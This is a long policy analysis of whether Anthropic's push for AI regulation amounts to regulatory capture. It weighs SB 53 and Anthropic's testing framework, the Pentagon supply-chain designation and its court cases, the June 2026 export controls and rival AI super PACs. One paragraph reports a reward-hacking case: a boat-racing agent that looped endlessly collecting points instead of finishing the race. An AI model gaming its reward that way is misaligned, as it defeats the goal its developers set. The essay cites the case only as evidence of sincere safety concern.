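By March 2026 Sacks had left his post as AI adviser and changed his charge. He said on the *All-In* podcast that Anthropic wanted a "permissioning regime", in which companies would need Washington's consent to release models or export chips. He allowed that its reasons might be ideological, but he still called it regulatory capture because the rules would create "moats that new entrants will not be able to overcome", as MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative site, quoted him. Unlike his October accusation that Anthropic was pursuing a strategy, this claim was about the rules' effects and would hold even if everyone at Anthropic were sincere.

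The dispute resumed in August, when investor Gavin Baker appeared on the same podcast. Baker said that people he trusted had heard Amodei predict that Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic's communications chief called this "complete and utter nonsense", according to Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*. Baker's story is second-hand and has no direct bearing on what any rule would do.

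Amodei replied on X on 15 August that Anthropic tries "very hard" to make proposals that slow down frontier developers and give smaller competitors an advantage. He gave three examples. SB 53 and SB 1047 exempted companies below a certain size, the federal tests that Anthropic favoured would be harder for the most capable models, and its preferred version of the "Pacing the Frontier" petition would restrain the leaders while leaving everyone else free to catch up. He also compared good regulation to a court system, which can seem stuffy and elitist but protects weak people better than mob justice does.

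In the same post, Amodei conceded that AI tends to concentrate power, as Ma (2026) noted in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*. He attributed this to scaling laws, the observed pattern that models improve as developers use more computing power to build them. If the best models require the most chips, only a few companies can afford to make them, with or without regulation.

Sacks published nine points in response two days later. 高 reports that he cited the economist George Stigler's account of capture, in which an industry with concentrated interests and ample resources gets rules that mainly serve itself, while the public is too scattered to resist. As evidence that Anthropic understood this, Sacks listed its hiring of former Biden officials, its large government affairs staff and its network of like-minded organisations. He called the testing agency that Amodei wanted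 a "DMV for AI", after the state offices that issue driving licences and are notorious for queues, and said it would handicap the United States against China.

Sacks's list shows that Anthropic has the means to influence legislation, but its rivals do too. Amodei had said the previous October that every major AI company, including Anthropic, hires officials from both parties. A company would hire lobbyists whether it wanted rules that served the public or itself.

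Kahn sided with Amodei on the main point. He argued that food safety rules are probably easier for restaurant chains than for family restaurants, yet San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants and the public is better off with the rules. The comparison is weaker than it seems because restaurants are cheap to open, so the trade can lose some entrants and stay competitive. Very few companies can afford to train a frontier model, so losing even one would matter for competition.

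Criticism also came from people who were not Anthropic's enemies. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir, is an investor in Anthropic and says he is proud of it. In September he called what OpenAI and Anthropic were pushing "very dangerous" and warned of "an oligopoly that controls all of our policy", according to Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?*. As an Anthropic investor he would profit from such an oligopoly, so his complaint runs against one of his own interests, though his venture firm also has stakes in many other companies. From the left, Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, wanted regulation, but not designed by Anthropic and OpenAI.

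### How a company can gain from a rule that binds it

Stigler argued in his 1971 paper that, as a rule, an industry acquires regulation and shapes it for its own benefit, because each company has more at stake than each citizen. A rule might bring each of five companies $100 million while costing each citizen a dollar or two, so the companies will hire lobbyists and the citizens will not notice. Stigler named four favours an industry might want from the state: subsidies, control over the entry of new competitors, price-fixing, and help against substitute products, as when butter producers want the state to suppress margarine.

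The standard example of entry control is American aviation. The Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly which routes, and in 40 years it never approved a new trunk carrier, as The Alpena News' opinion column *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026) notes. The column argues that a company that cannot repeal a law takes control of the people who enforce it. Unlike buying a favourable law, this kind of capture can happen years after a law is passed, even if the law is fair.

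In 1983 Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked for federal regulators, explained why such rules often have respectable supporters. Baptists campaigned for laws against Sunday alcohol sales because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers gained from the same laws because they had no legal competition on Sundays. Politicians could repeat the Baptists' reasons in public, while the bootleggers had a lasting interest in the laws. In 2023 Andreessen applied the comparison to AI, casting safety campaigners as the Baptists and certain chief executives as the bootleggers.

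Neither theory says when a company gains from a rule that it must itself obey. Steven Salop and David Scheffman worked that out in 1983, in a paper on raising rivals' costs. In its simplest form, a rule adds ΔC to a company's yearly costs. It also burdens the company's rivals, who raise their prices, and this lets the company raise its own price by Δp on each of the q units it sells. The company gains if

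Δp × q > ΔC

Suppose a rule costs a company $10 million a year, and the company sells 100 million units. If the rule raises its rivals' costs enough to let it charge 15 cents more per unit, it earns an extra $15 million and gains $5 million overall. If it can charge only 5 cents more, it loses $5 million. The company can gain even if it pays more to comply than any rival does, but it gains nothing from a rule that leaves its rivals' costs and prices unchanged.

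The type of cost matters too. A charge on every unit sold pushes prices up directly. A fixed yearly cost, such as the salaries of people who write safety reports, gives a rival little reason to raise prices because it does not raise the cost of serving another customer. It helps the other companies only if it is big enough to drive a rival out or keep a new one from entering. Most duties in frontier AI bills impose fixed costs.

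If Anthropic is capturing its regulators, one would expect the rules it supports to apply to the competitors that threaten it, and to cost them more than they cost Anthropic. One would also expect Anthropic to have helped draft the rules, and to avoid any that seriously hurt it. New developers should find it harder to enter the market once the rules are in force.

### SB 53 and the size of the burden

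SB 53 covers the wrong companies to shield Anthropic from competition. Anthropic competes mainly with Google, OpenAI and other very large developers, which can comply as easily as it can. The law's heavier duties do not apply to a new developer until it earns more than $500 million a year.

Amodei exaggerated in August when he wrote that the law "completely" exempts smaller companies. The law firm ZwillGen points out that smaller frontier developers still have to publish basic facts about each new model, such as its release date, languages and intended uses.

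Fixed costs do fall more heavily on a smaller company. The table shows two hypothetical yearly costs as a share of revenue. The first might cover a few staff to write and publish the documents SB 53 requires, and the second might cover the outside testing and tighter security that Anthropic has since proposed.

| Yearly revenue | A cost of $2 million | A cost of $50 million |
|---|---|---|
| **$500 million** | 0.4% | 10% |
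| **$5 billion** | 0.04% | 1% |
| **$50 billion** | 0.004% | 0.1% |

Relative to its revenue, a developer just above the threshold would pay a hundred times as much as one with $50 billion in revenue. This part of the charge against SB 53 is true. The law's penalties also fall more heavily on smaller developers. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of revenue for a developer just above the threshold, but less than 0.002% for Anthropic, whose revenue was running at $65 billion a year in August 2026, according to a Bloomberg report that Kahn cites.

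But a cost of 0.4% of revenue will not keep anyone out of this business. SB 1047 paired the same computing threshold with $100 million in computing costs, and $2 million is a small addition to a training bill of that size. A developer just below the revenue threshold avoids most of the $2 million.

Anthropic's possible gain is also tiny. Under generous assumptions, a rival with $500 million in revenue raises its prices by 0.4% to recover the $2 million, loses 2% of its sales as a result, and all of those customers go to Anthropic. If Anthropic keeps 40% of the $10 million in new sales as profit, it earns $4 million against a compliance cost of $2 million. Salop and Scheffman's condition holds, but the $2 million net gain is about sixteen minutes' revenue, too little to be worth a fight with the White House.

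One version of the argument is stronger. Anthropic was already publishing most of what SB 53 requires, so its extra cost was close to zero, and almost any burden on a less careful rival would satisfy the condition. In its registration statement for investors, which Lansing (2026) quotes in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, the company warned that regulators could use its disclosures to scrutinise it more closely than less transparent competitors. A law that makes everyone disclose removes that disadvantage, which benefits Anthropic commercially without keeping anyone out of the market. But a company that honestly thought all developers should disclose would also want such a law.

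### Who shaped the text

Anthropic says it influenced SB 53, but in a direction that would help smaller rivals, which is the opposite of what the capture charge implies. A company that wanted to burden those rivals would have asked for a low revenue threshold. Amodei says that Anthropic proposed the exemption for smaller companies and objected that SB 1047's threshold was too low. His word is the only evidence that Anthropic proposed the exemption, but legislators did raise SB 53's threshold from $100 million to $500 million just before Anthropic endorsed the bill. A cynic can reply that exempting companies too small to be a threat let Anthropic look generous while giving up little.

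The advocacy groups' sponsorship of the bill is weaker evidence against the charge than it might seem. In Yandle's story, the Baptists' names are on the petition. If Anthropic worked through allies, as Sacks alleges, the official record would still list those groups as the sponsors. To support the allegation, he would need evidence that the company paid for the sponsors' work or supplied their text, and the list of organisations in his August post falls well short of that.

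Stigler's theory is an awkward one for Sacks to cite, because it concerns what an organised industry gets from the state, and in 2025 most of the organised industry was on the other side from Anthropic. The trade associations had the members and the lobbyists, and the California Legislature amended SB 53 in ways that suited them. The late changes removed the audits, cut the maximum penalty, limited some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, and excused false statements that a developer had made reasonably and in good faith. If industry captured any part of the bill, these changes are the best evidence of it. Anthropic benefited from them too, since it has to obey the law.

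SB 53 also gives no official the power to stop a developer from releasing a model. A similar power of refusal made the Civil Aeronautics Board so useful to the established airlines. On the evidence so far, the charge of capture does not hold for this law.

### Anthropic's testing proposals

The charge is much more plausible against Anthropic's later proposals. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) published its Advanced AI Framework, a set of recommendations mainly for the US federal government.

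| | SB 53 | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|
| **Computing threshold** | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^25 operations |
| **Size threshold** | Revenue above $500 million, for the heavier duties | AI revenue above $500 million, or more than $1 billion a year spent on AI research and development |
| **Developers below the size threshold** | Report incidents and publish basic facts about new models | No duties |
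| **Outside evaluation** | None | Regular, starting within six months of enactment |
| **Penalties** | Up to $1 million per violation | Rise with repeated violations and with global revenue |
| **Power over releases** | None | Several options, including a ban on new models until the developer corrects a violation |

Anthropic's role in drafting the proposals is public. Amodei wrote that the company would give them "substantial financial backing", and it later circulated its own federal bill in Congress.

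The framework's thresholds are lower than SB 53's. The European Union also uses 10^25 operations to identify the models it regulates more strictly (DLA Piper, 2025). Andreessen Horowitz, arguing against SB 1047, cited an estimate that training runs grow about fourfold a year. At that rate, a developer at 10^25 operations would take about twenty months to reach 10^26, so the framework could cover some companies a year or two before SB 53 would.

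The clause on research spending matters more because it would cover a young company that has raised billions of dollars and sold almost nothing. This makes sense for safety, since a model can be dangerous before it makes money. But such a company is also the most likely to become a serious new competitor to Anthropic. When discussing a $500 million revenue test with WIRED, Cesar Fernandez, who handles Anthropic's relations with state governments, said it was "hard to imagine a startup meeting that threshold". WIRED replied that a handful of promising startups might. Adding the spending test would bring more startups under the rules.

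Such a company would also feel the cost. Spending $50 million a year on testing and security would take 5% of a $1 billion research budget, with no revenue to cover it, but less than 0.1% of Anthropic's sales. The 5% probably wouldn't stop anyone, but the work might delay a release or use up scarce engineers, which would hurt a challenger more than the leader.

### The case for worrying about licensing

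The strongest version of the charge does not depend on SB 53 harming anyone. It predicts that disclosure laws will establish that frontier AI is dangerous enough to regulate, and that a few years later the companies that supported those laws will say disclosure is not enough. The government will then require testing and create an agency to supervise it, and the companies that helped design the tests will find them easy to pass.

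Anthropic's positions have followed this path so far. The company supported transparency in 2025. In 2026 Fernandez told WIRED that transparency and self-reporting were "no longer sufficient", and Amodei called for compulsory tests modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration's checks on aircraft. He added that still more aggressive measures might be needed, perhaps soon. He says the risks have become clear since 2025, above all when Anthropic's Mythos model showed what AI could do in cyberattacks. The sequence is therefore as consistent with an honest response to evidence as it is with a plan.

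Large developers would have advantages under such a system. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already employ the lawyers, security teams and technical staff needed for a complex certification process, while startups and open-source developers would find it harder, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). The three companies also have access to officials, who briefed them in May 2026 when the Trump administration was planning a government review of new models, according to a New York Times report recounted in The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Anthropic Courted Trump*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has reportedly discussed with industry a body like FINRA, the industry-funded regulator of American stockbrokers, according to the law firm King & Spalding. Companies that pay for their own regulator have an unusually good chance of influencing it. By mid-2026, the heads of all three developers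 favoured some federal oversight, so Stigler's picture of an industry acquiring its own regulation fitted much better than it had a year earlier.

Anthropic's framework answers part of this charge. It does not require a developer to get permission before each release. An agency could act only on listed violations, such as a missing risk report, an unqualified evaluator, or an outside finding of significant catastrophic risk. The safeguards it offers include requiring the agency to go to court for a remedy, barring it from relying on its own view of the risk, and making it treat equally capable models alike. An agency bound by these limits would have far less room to protect incumbents than the Civil Aeronautics Board, which could turn an airline away on the vague ground that the public did not need it.

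However, the safeguards are options that legislators can "mix and match", and Amodei's essay goes further than the framework. An aircraft maker cannot sell a new design until the aviation authority has certified it. If Congress took his comparison with aircraft literally, developers would need approval in advance, and Sacks's phrase "permissioning regime" would be accurate.

A shortage of evaluators could produce the queues that Sacks predicts even without formal approval. The framework would make outside evaluation compulsory within six months, though it acknowledges that no mature evaluation industry exists yet. If only a few organisations are qualified, they will first serve the developers they already work with. A licensing system for evaluators, which the framework suggests exploring, would improve their quality but might reduce their number. The framework also raises the ideas of having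 an agency assign evaluators at random and paying them from a common industry fund, both of which would help newcomers.

Open-weight models raise the most serious difficulty. Under the framework, an evaluator would judge whether a model "as deployed", with its safeguards, poses a significant risk. Anthropic can block dangerous requests, watch for misuse and cut off a customer. The developer of an open model can do none of these things once people have downloaded it. A closed model could therefore pass while an equally capable open one failed. In extreme cases the agency could also order a developer to restrict access to a model already in use, an order the developer of an open model could not carry out.

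This may be the right outcome, if the open model is more dangerous. It is also what Stigler's butter producers wanted, a rule that suppresses the cheaper substitute. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made this accusation after Anthropic publicised an AI-powered cyberattack. Fortune reported that he told a senator who had expressed alarm, "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture," and said the aim was to restrict open-source models. Amodei says that good rules would leave room for open models and test them only as they approach the frontier. That would protect the weaker open models, but the ones that could take customers from Claude are near the frontier.

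### Rules that would hurt Anthropic

Several parts of the framework would be odd choices for a company seeking protection. Fines that scale with global revenue would cost Anthropic far more than a challenger, whereas SB 53's penalties favor larger companies. The framework would also give companies no legal immunity for complying with federal rules, so people harmed by a model could still sue under state law. In 1997, by contrast, the tobacco companies offered to accept regulation in exchange for protection from lawsuits.

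The power to block a release would first affect the company with the most capable models, which is often Anthropic. Anthropic has little reason to expect leniency, since the Trump administration temporarily restricted foreign access to its Fable 5 model in June 2026. A leading developer might still accept the risk of an occasional delay in return for rules that also slow its closest competitors. "Pacing the Frontier" shows that the leader would lose its lead if a rule slowed only the best model, but keep it if the rule slowed every developer near the frontier equally. Amodei says Anthropic prefers a rule that lets the others catch up.

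The registration statement is consistent with Amodei's account. In it, Anthropic told investors that the rules it advocates could raise its compliance costs and "slow our growth relative to competitors". The law punishes companies that mislead investors, so this is stronger evidence than a post on X, but it is still modest. Companies list every risk they can think of in these filings, and "could" commits Anthropic to very little. The risk section also would not normally mention that a rule might help the company.

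### Belief and profit

Much of the argument on both sides has been about motives. *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, asks for scepticism because Amodei has so much money at stake in AI. Lansing thinks supporting SB 53 was good publicity and that Anthropic does not want regulation taken out of its own hands. The accusers have come under similar suspicion. According to Michigan Public (2025), the New York Times examined Sacks's position as both a government adviser and a major technology investor. Sacks said the newspaper had ignored or distorted the facts.

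There is decent evidence that the fear is sincere. In his essay, Clark recalls a post he and Amodei published in December 2016, when both worked at OpenAI. It described a program they had trained to win points in a boat-racing game. The program found a spot where it could collect points forever and stayed there, crashing and catching fire, instead of finishing the race. Years before Anthropic existed and had a market to protect, the two men were worried about systems that pursue the wrong goal.

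Sincerity does not clear the company, though. Yandle's Baptists and bootleggers were different people, but a company can be both. Its leaders may believe that powerful models need testing, and may find this easier to believe because the tests would suit them. They would then overlook the costs to open-weight developers without meaning to harm them, and a rule that shuts out a startup does the same damage whatever its motive. Sacks's March 2026 version of the charge is therefore better than his original post, because it can be checked against the text of a bill.

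Legislators cannot find out what Amodei really wants, but they can change the clauses that would favour Anthropic. They could raise the research-spending threshold, have evaluators assigned at random and paid from a common fund, and write a separate standard for open-weight models. If Anthropic fought those changes, its critics would have much better evidence than they have now.

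## Pressure on Anthropic from government and industry

David Sacks's accusation in October 2025 did Anthropic little direct harm. Much heavier pressure came in 2026, when the Trump administration told every federal agency to drop Anthropic's products, declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain and, for eighteen days in June, barred foreigners from its best models. Much of this had causes other than Anthropic's support for regulation, so another developer can't treat all of it as the likely consequence of endorsing a bill.

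### Relations before the Pentagon dispute

Anthropic and the White House were already on poor terms in 2025. Amodei had urged the administration to drop the proposed moratorium on state AI laws, calling it "too blunt", according to Quartz's *Tensions are brewing between Anthropic and the White House over AI regulation*. He did not attend Trump's September dinner for technology executives, and Anthropic had reportedly refused to let federal law enforcement use Claude for domestic surveillance. In a post quoted in 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*, Sacks accused the company of trying to "backdoor Woke AI and other AI regulations through Blue states".

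The government kept buying Claude anyway. In July 2025, the month the Senate voted down the moratorium, the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. In August, the company agreed to supply all three branches of government. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September, and that autumn it was discussing a new deployment of Claude with the Pentagon. These facts come from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin's ruling in one of Anthropic's two lawsuits.

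### The quarrel over military use

During the autumn talks, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that AI made possible a kind of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either limit and could not see how the military used the model.

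The Pentagon argued that elected officials and their appointees decide how the military fights, and that a supplier should not have a veto. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to either limit. If his account is accurate, a commander had good reason to object. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operations.

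On 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth met Amodei and gave him three days to accept. Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but said other suppliers had never raised them. He said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the limits. The threats were hard to reconcile, since the first treated Claude as a danger to the military and the second treated it as essential.

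Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About ninety minutes later Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The same day, OpenAI announced its own deal to supply the Pentagon.

### Two designations, two courts

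Hegseth's formal determination of 3 March rested on two procurement statutes. Anthropic had to sue twice because Congress had assigned challenges under one of them to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| **Origin** | Defence procurement law of 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| **Risk covered** | An "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system | Sabotage, malicious functions, data extraction or other manipulation of a system |
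| **Court** | Federal district court in northern California | D.C. Circuit |
| **Interim ruling** | Suspended on 26 March | Left in force on 8 April |
| **Main ruling** | Unlawful (27 August) | Lawful, by 2 votes to 1 (25 September) |

In California, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's actions would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for those actions. The government could then avoid liability by proving that it would have taken the same actions without that motive.

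Lin found ample evidence of motive. In his announcement, Hegseth complained of Anthropic's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". Michael wrote in a four-page memorandum, which contained the government's whole rationale, that the risk had grown partly because the company was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Yet on 4 March, the day after the determination, Michael emailed Amodei a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Lin thought nobody would write this to a suspected saboteur. She also held that Hegseth had no authority to forbid contractors from dealing with Anthropic, and that the government had denied the company a chance to respond beforehand. The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

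The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly. It pointed out that the company had campaigned for AI safety for years and faced no consequences until it refused the contract terms. Lin answered that the limits had been in place for two years while officials praised Claude and gave Anthropic a high security clearance. Michael had dismissed Lin's preliminary ruling in March as "a disgrace" with "dozens of factual errors", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*.

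The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on the other statute. Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, both Trump appointees, held that the Pentagon "had ample support" for treating Claude as a risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic had argued that the statute was aimed at hostile states and other bad actors. The majority gave the statute's verbs their plainest meanings, reading "manipulate" as to control skilfully and "deny" as to decline to allow, which made the supplier's motive irrelevant. This reading makes some practical sense, because losing a tool in the middle of an operation harms a commander just as much when the supplier meant well.

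Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had been worried about "nefarious actors" who use deception, and warned that under the majority's reading, any contractor able to enforce restrictions on its product becomes a risk once the Pentagon finds those restrictions unreasonable. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which had supported Anthropic in the case, agrees with her in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) and calls the ruling a troubling precedent.

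The majority's worry about the technology itself is less convincing. Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But the government conceded in California that Claude is no riskier in this respect than any other company's model.

Differences between the statutes explain only part of the conflict between the rulings. Lin found violations of the First and Fifth Amendments, while the D.C. Circuit held that Hegseth had not exceeded his constitutional authority, according to Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. For now, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work on them. Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's sales to other agencies and its dealings with contractors that are unrelated to Pentagon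 systems.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of bad motive, and that he had skipped the notice Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The docket showed no decision by mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree because it has reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are weak evidence for a forecast.

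### Was it a penalty for supporting regulation?

In a memo to staff on 27 February, which later leaked, Amodei wrote that the Pentagon disfavoured Anthropic because it had not supported Trump, because it supported AI regulation and because it had kept to its two limits. The memo is good evidence of what he thought, but he was in no position to know the officials' motives.

The officials' own documents suggest that the contract dispute led to the determination. In his memorandum, Michael complained about the terms of service, the alleged approval role, the publicity and an Anthropic executive's questions about a military operation, none of which concerns an AI bill. The D.C. Circuit's April order, reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), also attributed the determination to a refusal by Anthropic. The timing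 fits this explanation too, since Anthropic kept its military business for almost six months after endorsing SB 53, then lost it within a day of publicly refusing Hegseth's terms.

Earlier quarrels over regulation may still have made the punishment harsher. A company with friends in the White House might have lost the contract quietly, and Hegseth's sneer at "effective altruism", a philanthropic movement that has funded much AI safety work, had little to do with procurement. It is hard to tell how much the quarrels mattered, because no rival is known to have refused the same terms. According to Lin's findings, the government punished Anthropic for publicly criticising its plans for military AI, but there is no good evidence that it punished the company for endorsing SB 53.

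### The export controls of June 2026

On 12 June the administration ordered Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. The company said it could comply only by switching both models off for every customer, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026). The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

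The government said it imposed the export controls because of national security concerns. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that Commerce lifted them after reviewing those concerns, and the Washington Examiner added that Anthropic had first strengthened the models' safeguards. News reports of the order mention only Anthropic's two models, but that doesn't rule out restrictions on other developers.

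Nothing in these reports connects the controls to Anthropic's policy positions. The security explanation is plausible, since the earlier Mythos model was reportedly skilled at finding software vulnerabilities. Anthropic also had not retreated on regulation when Commerce lifted the controls, in the same month that the company published its framework. The quick reversal is some evidence against a political motive, but it does not rule one out, because an official who wanted to hurt Anthropic could have been satisfied with an eighteen-day shutdown.

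The order also showed that the government can already use export law to halt a frontier model, even though Congress has not granted any of the powers over releases that Anthropic's framework describes.

### What Anthropic conceded

In his first response to the White House, a statement in October 2025, Amodei mostly emphasized agreement. He said that Anthropic had praised Trump's AI Action Plan and joined a White House pledge on health care, and that he had discussed American leadership in AI with the president at an energy summit. He wrote that the company and the administration "want the same thing". 404 Media described this as grovelling and thought its purpose was to calm investors. Amodei made no concessions on policy. He defended the company's support for SB 53 and promised to "stand up for the policies we believe are right".

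Anthropic conceded more in the Pentagon talks. It agreed to allow offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, which its commercial terms restricted, and repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Even after suing, it said its focus remained on "working productively with the government", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. It briefed senior officials on Mythos before releasing the model outside the company, later gave government partners access, and committed resources to securing critical software at no charge to national security customers. Amodei met White House officials in April to discuss working together on the model.

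He was much less polite in private. In his February memo, he called the safeguards in OpenAI's Pentagon deal "safety theater" and accused OpenAI and the Pentagon of lying about them.

Anthropic asked for stricter rules in June 2026 than it had in 2025, and Amodei gave $1 million to a super PAC that favours AI safeguards, according to Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*.

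### The industry's mixed response

TechNet and CCIA, two trade associations that had opposed SB 53 unless legislators amended it, took Anthropic's side in court. In TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), they and two other associations argued that the Pentagon had turned a disagreement over contract terms into a threat to the whole industry. Many of their members had built Claude into products they sold to the government, and were trying to work out from social media posts whether they had to rebuild those products.

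Chamber of Progress, which had opposed SB 53 outright, signed a brief in support of Anthropic with the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (2026) and other civil liberties groups. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed another supporting brief in a personal capacity. The D.C. Circuit's docket lists only one brief on the government's side, from a senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute.

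The associations were protecting their members, any of which might be the next to disagree with the Pentagon. Their briefs show that a company can disagree with its industry over a bill and still have the industry's support when the government attacks an interest they share. By contrast, American oil companies that disagreed with their industry over methane said they had lost standing with their peers.

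Constantin reported that by July 2026 Anthropic was alone in nearly every large AI policy fight, including the one over open-weight models. This isolation has no obvious financial cost, but it probably makes Anthropic's proposals harder to pass, since legislators hear one developer propose them and the others object.

### Costs beside commercial results

After the February announcements, more than a hundred worried businesses asked Anthropic what the designation meant for them, and one partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model on a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that if the full ban took effect, it expected to lose 50 to 100 per cent of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and "multiple billions of dollars" of its 2026 revenue.

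Anthropic was seeking an injunction when it gave those figures, so it had reason to choose high ones. Even a $3 billion loss would be less than 5% of the $65 billion a year it was earning by August. In July, Constantin described Anthropic as both the most valuable startup in the world and the most isolated lab in its industry.

The government used this success against Anthropic in court, arguing that the company's valuation had risen and that it was still speaking freely. Lin replied that her injunction had prevented the damage. She was right about the worst of it, because Hegseth's ban, taken literally, would have cut Anthropic off from every cloud company that also works for the military, and a developer needs computing power to train and run its models. But her injunction did not affect the designation under the 2018 law, and Anthropic grew quickly even though that designation remained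 in force from March onwards.

Constantin thinks Anthropic's isolation and its success are connected. The most likely connection is that a company with the best models can annoy people without much harm to its business. Business customers kept paying high prices for Claude after the president called Anthropic a radical left company. A developer with a weaker product, or one that depended more on federal contracts, would probably suffer more from the same treatment.

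### Would it deter other developers?

In a court brief, trade associations said technology companies would "rationally recalculate" whether selling to the government is worth the risk. In another brief, 38 people who work at major AI companies warned that the government's actions would "chill open deliberation" about the technology among employees. Neither group cited a company that had held back from endorsing an AI bill.

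No frontier developer is known to have said publicly that Anthropic's treatment changed its position on regulation. This is weak evidence that no developer's position changed, because a company frightened into silence would be unlikely to say so. Developers' later actions are more informative. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an audit body less than five months after the designation. But that spring the White House had itself considered reviewing new models, so he risked less than Anthropic had with SB 53.

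The legal danger is also narrower than the headlines suggested, because the D.C. Circuit's reading covers restrictions that a supplier places on its product. Under that reading, a developer that accepted the Pentagon's terms could endorse any bill without becoming a supply-chain risk. The White House's attacks over SB 53 in 2025 were mostly posts on X.

A cautious executive who wants a bill to pass might still leave the endorsement to others. If a developer earns $1 billion a year from federal agencies and military contractors, and thinks that endorsing a bill carries a 2% chance of losing that business for a year, the expected loss is $20 million. That is ten times the $2 million that complying with SB 53 might cost.

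## Rival election funds backed by AI companies and investors

Since 2025, politicians who write AI bills have risked facing an expensive campaign against them. In August 2025, AI investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that opposes state regulation of AI. A rival network, Public First, followed within months, and its best-known donor is Anthropic. The two networks spent about $64 million supporting and opposing candidates for Congress in the 2026 elections, a third of it on one primary in Manhattan.

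### Leading the Future

Leading the Future wants Congress to pass a single national framework to override stricter state laws, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, part of a tracker that writer Molly White builds from Federal Election Commission filings. The main committee passes money to Think Big, which supports or attacks Democrats, and to American Mission, which supports Republicans. In mid-October, another committee, Building the Future, began advertising for candidates who favour data centres. An affiliated nonprofit, Build American AI, campaigns on issues and does not have to name its donors.

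Four people gave $75 million of the $80.8 million raised by the network's super PACs. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz of Andreessen Horowitz gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $12.5 million each. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported in April that Leading the Future and its affiliates said they had raised more than $140 million. The larger figure may include pledges or gifts to the nonprofit.

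The founders copied Fairshake, a cryptocurrency industry super PAC network that spent heavily against candidates who opposed the industry. In 2024 Fairshake spent $40 million to defeat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio. According to The Argument, its victories made many other politicians hesitate to propose rules for crypto. If the method works, it mainly affects legislators who never become targets, so election results alone cannot measure its effect.

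Leading the Future also supports candidates it hopes to work with. In May 2026 American Mission spent $260,000 to support Jay Obernolte, according to *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, an anonymous tracker critical of AI money in politics. A few weeks later Obernolte released his draft bill on preemption. He was already a congressman with a long interest in the subject, so the money may not have influenced the draft.

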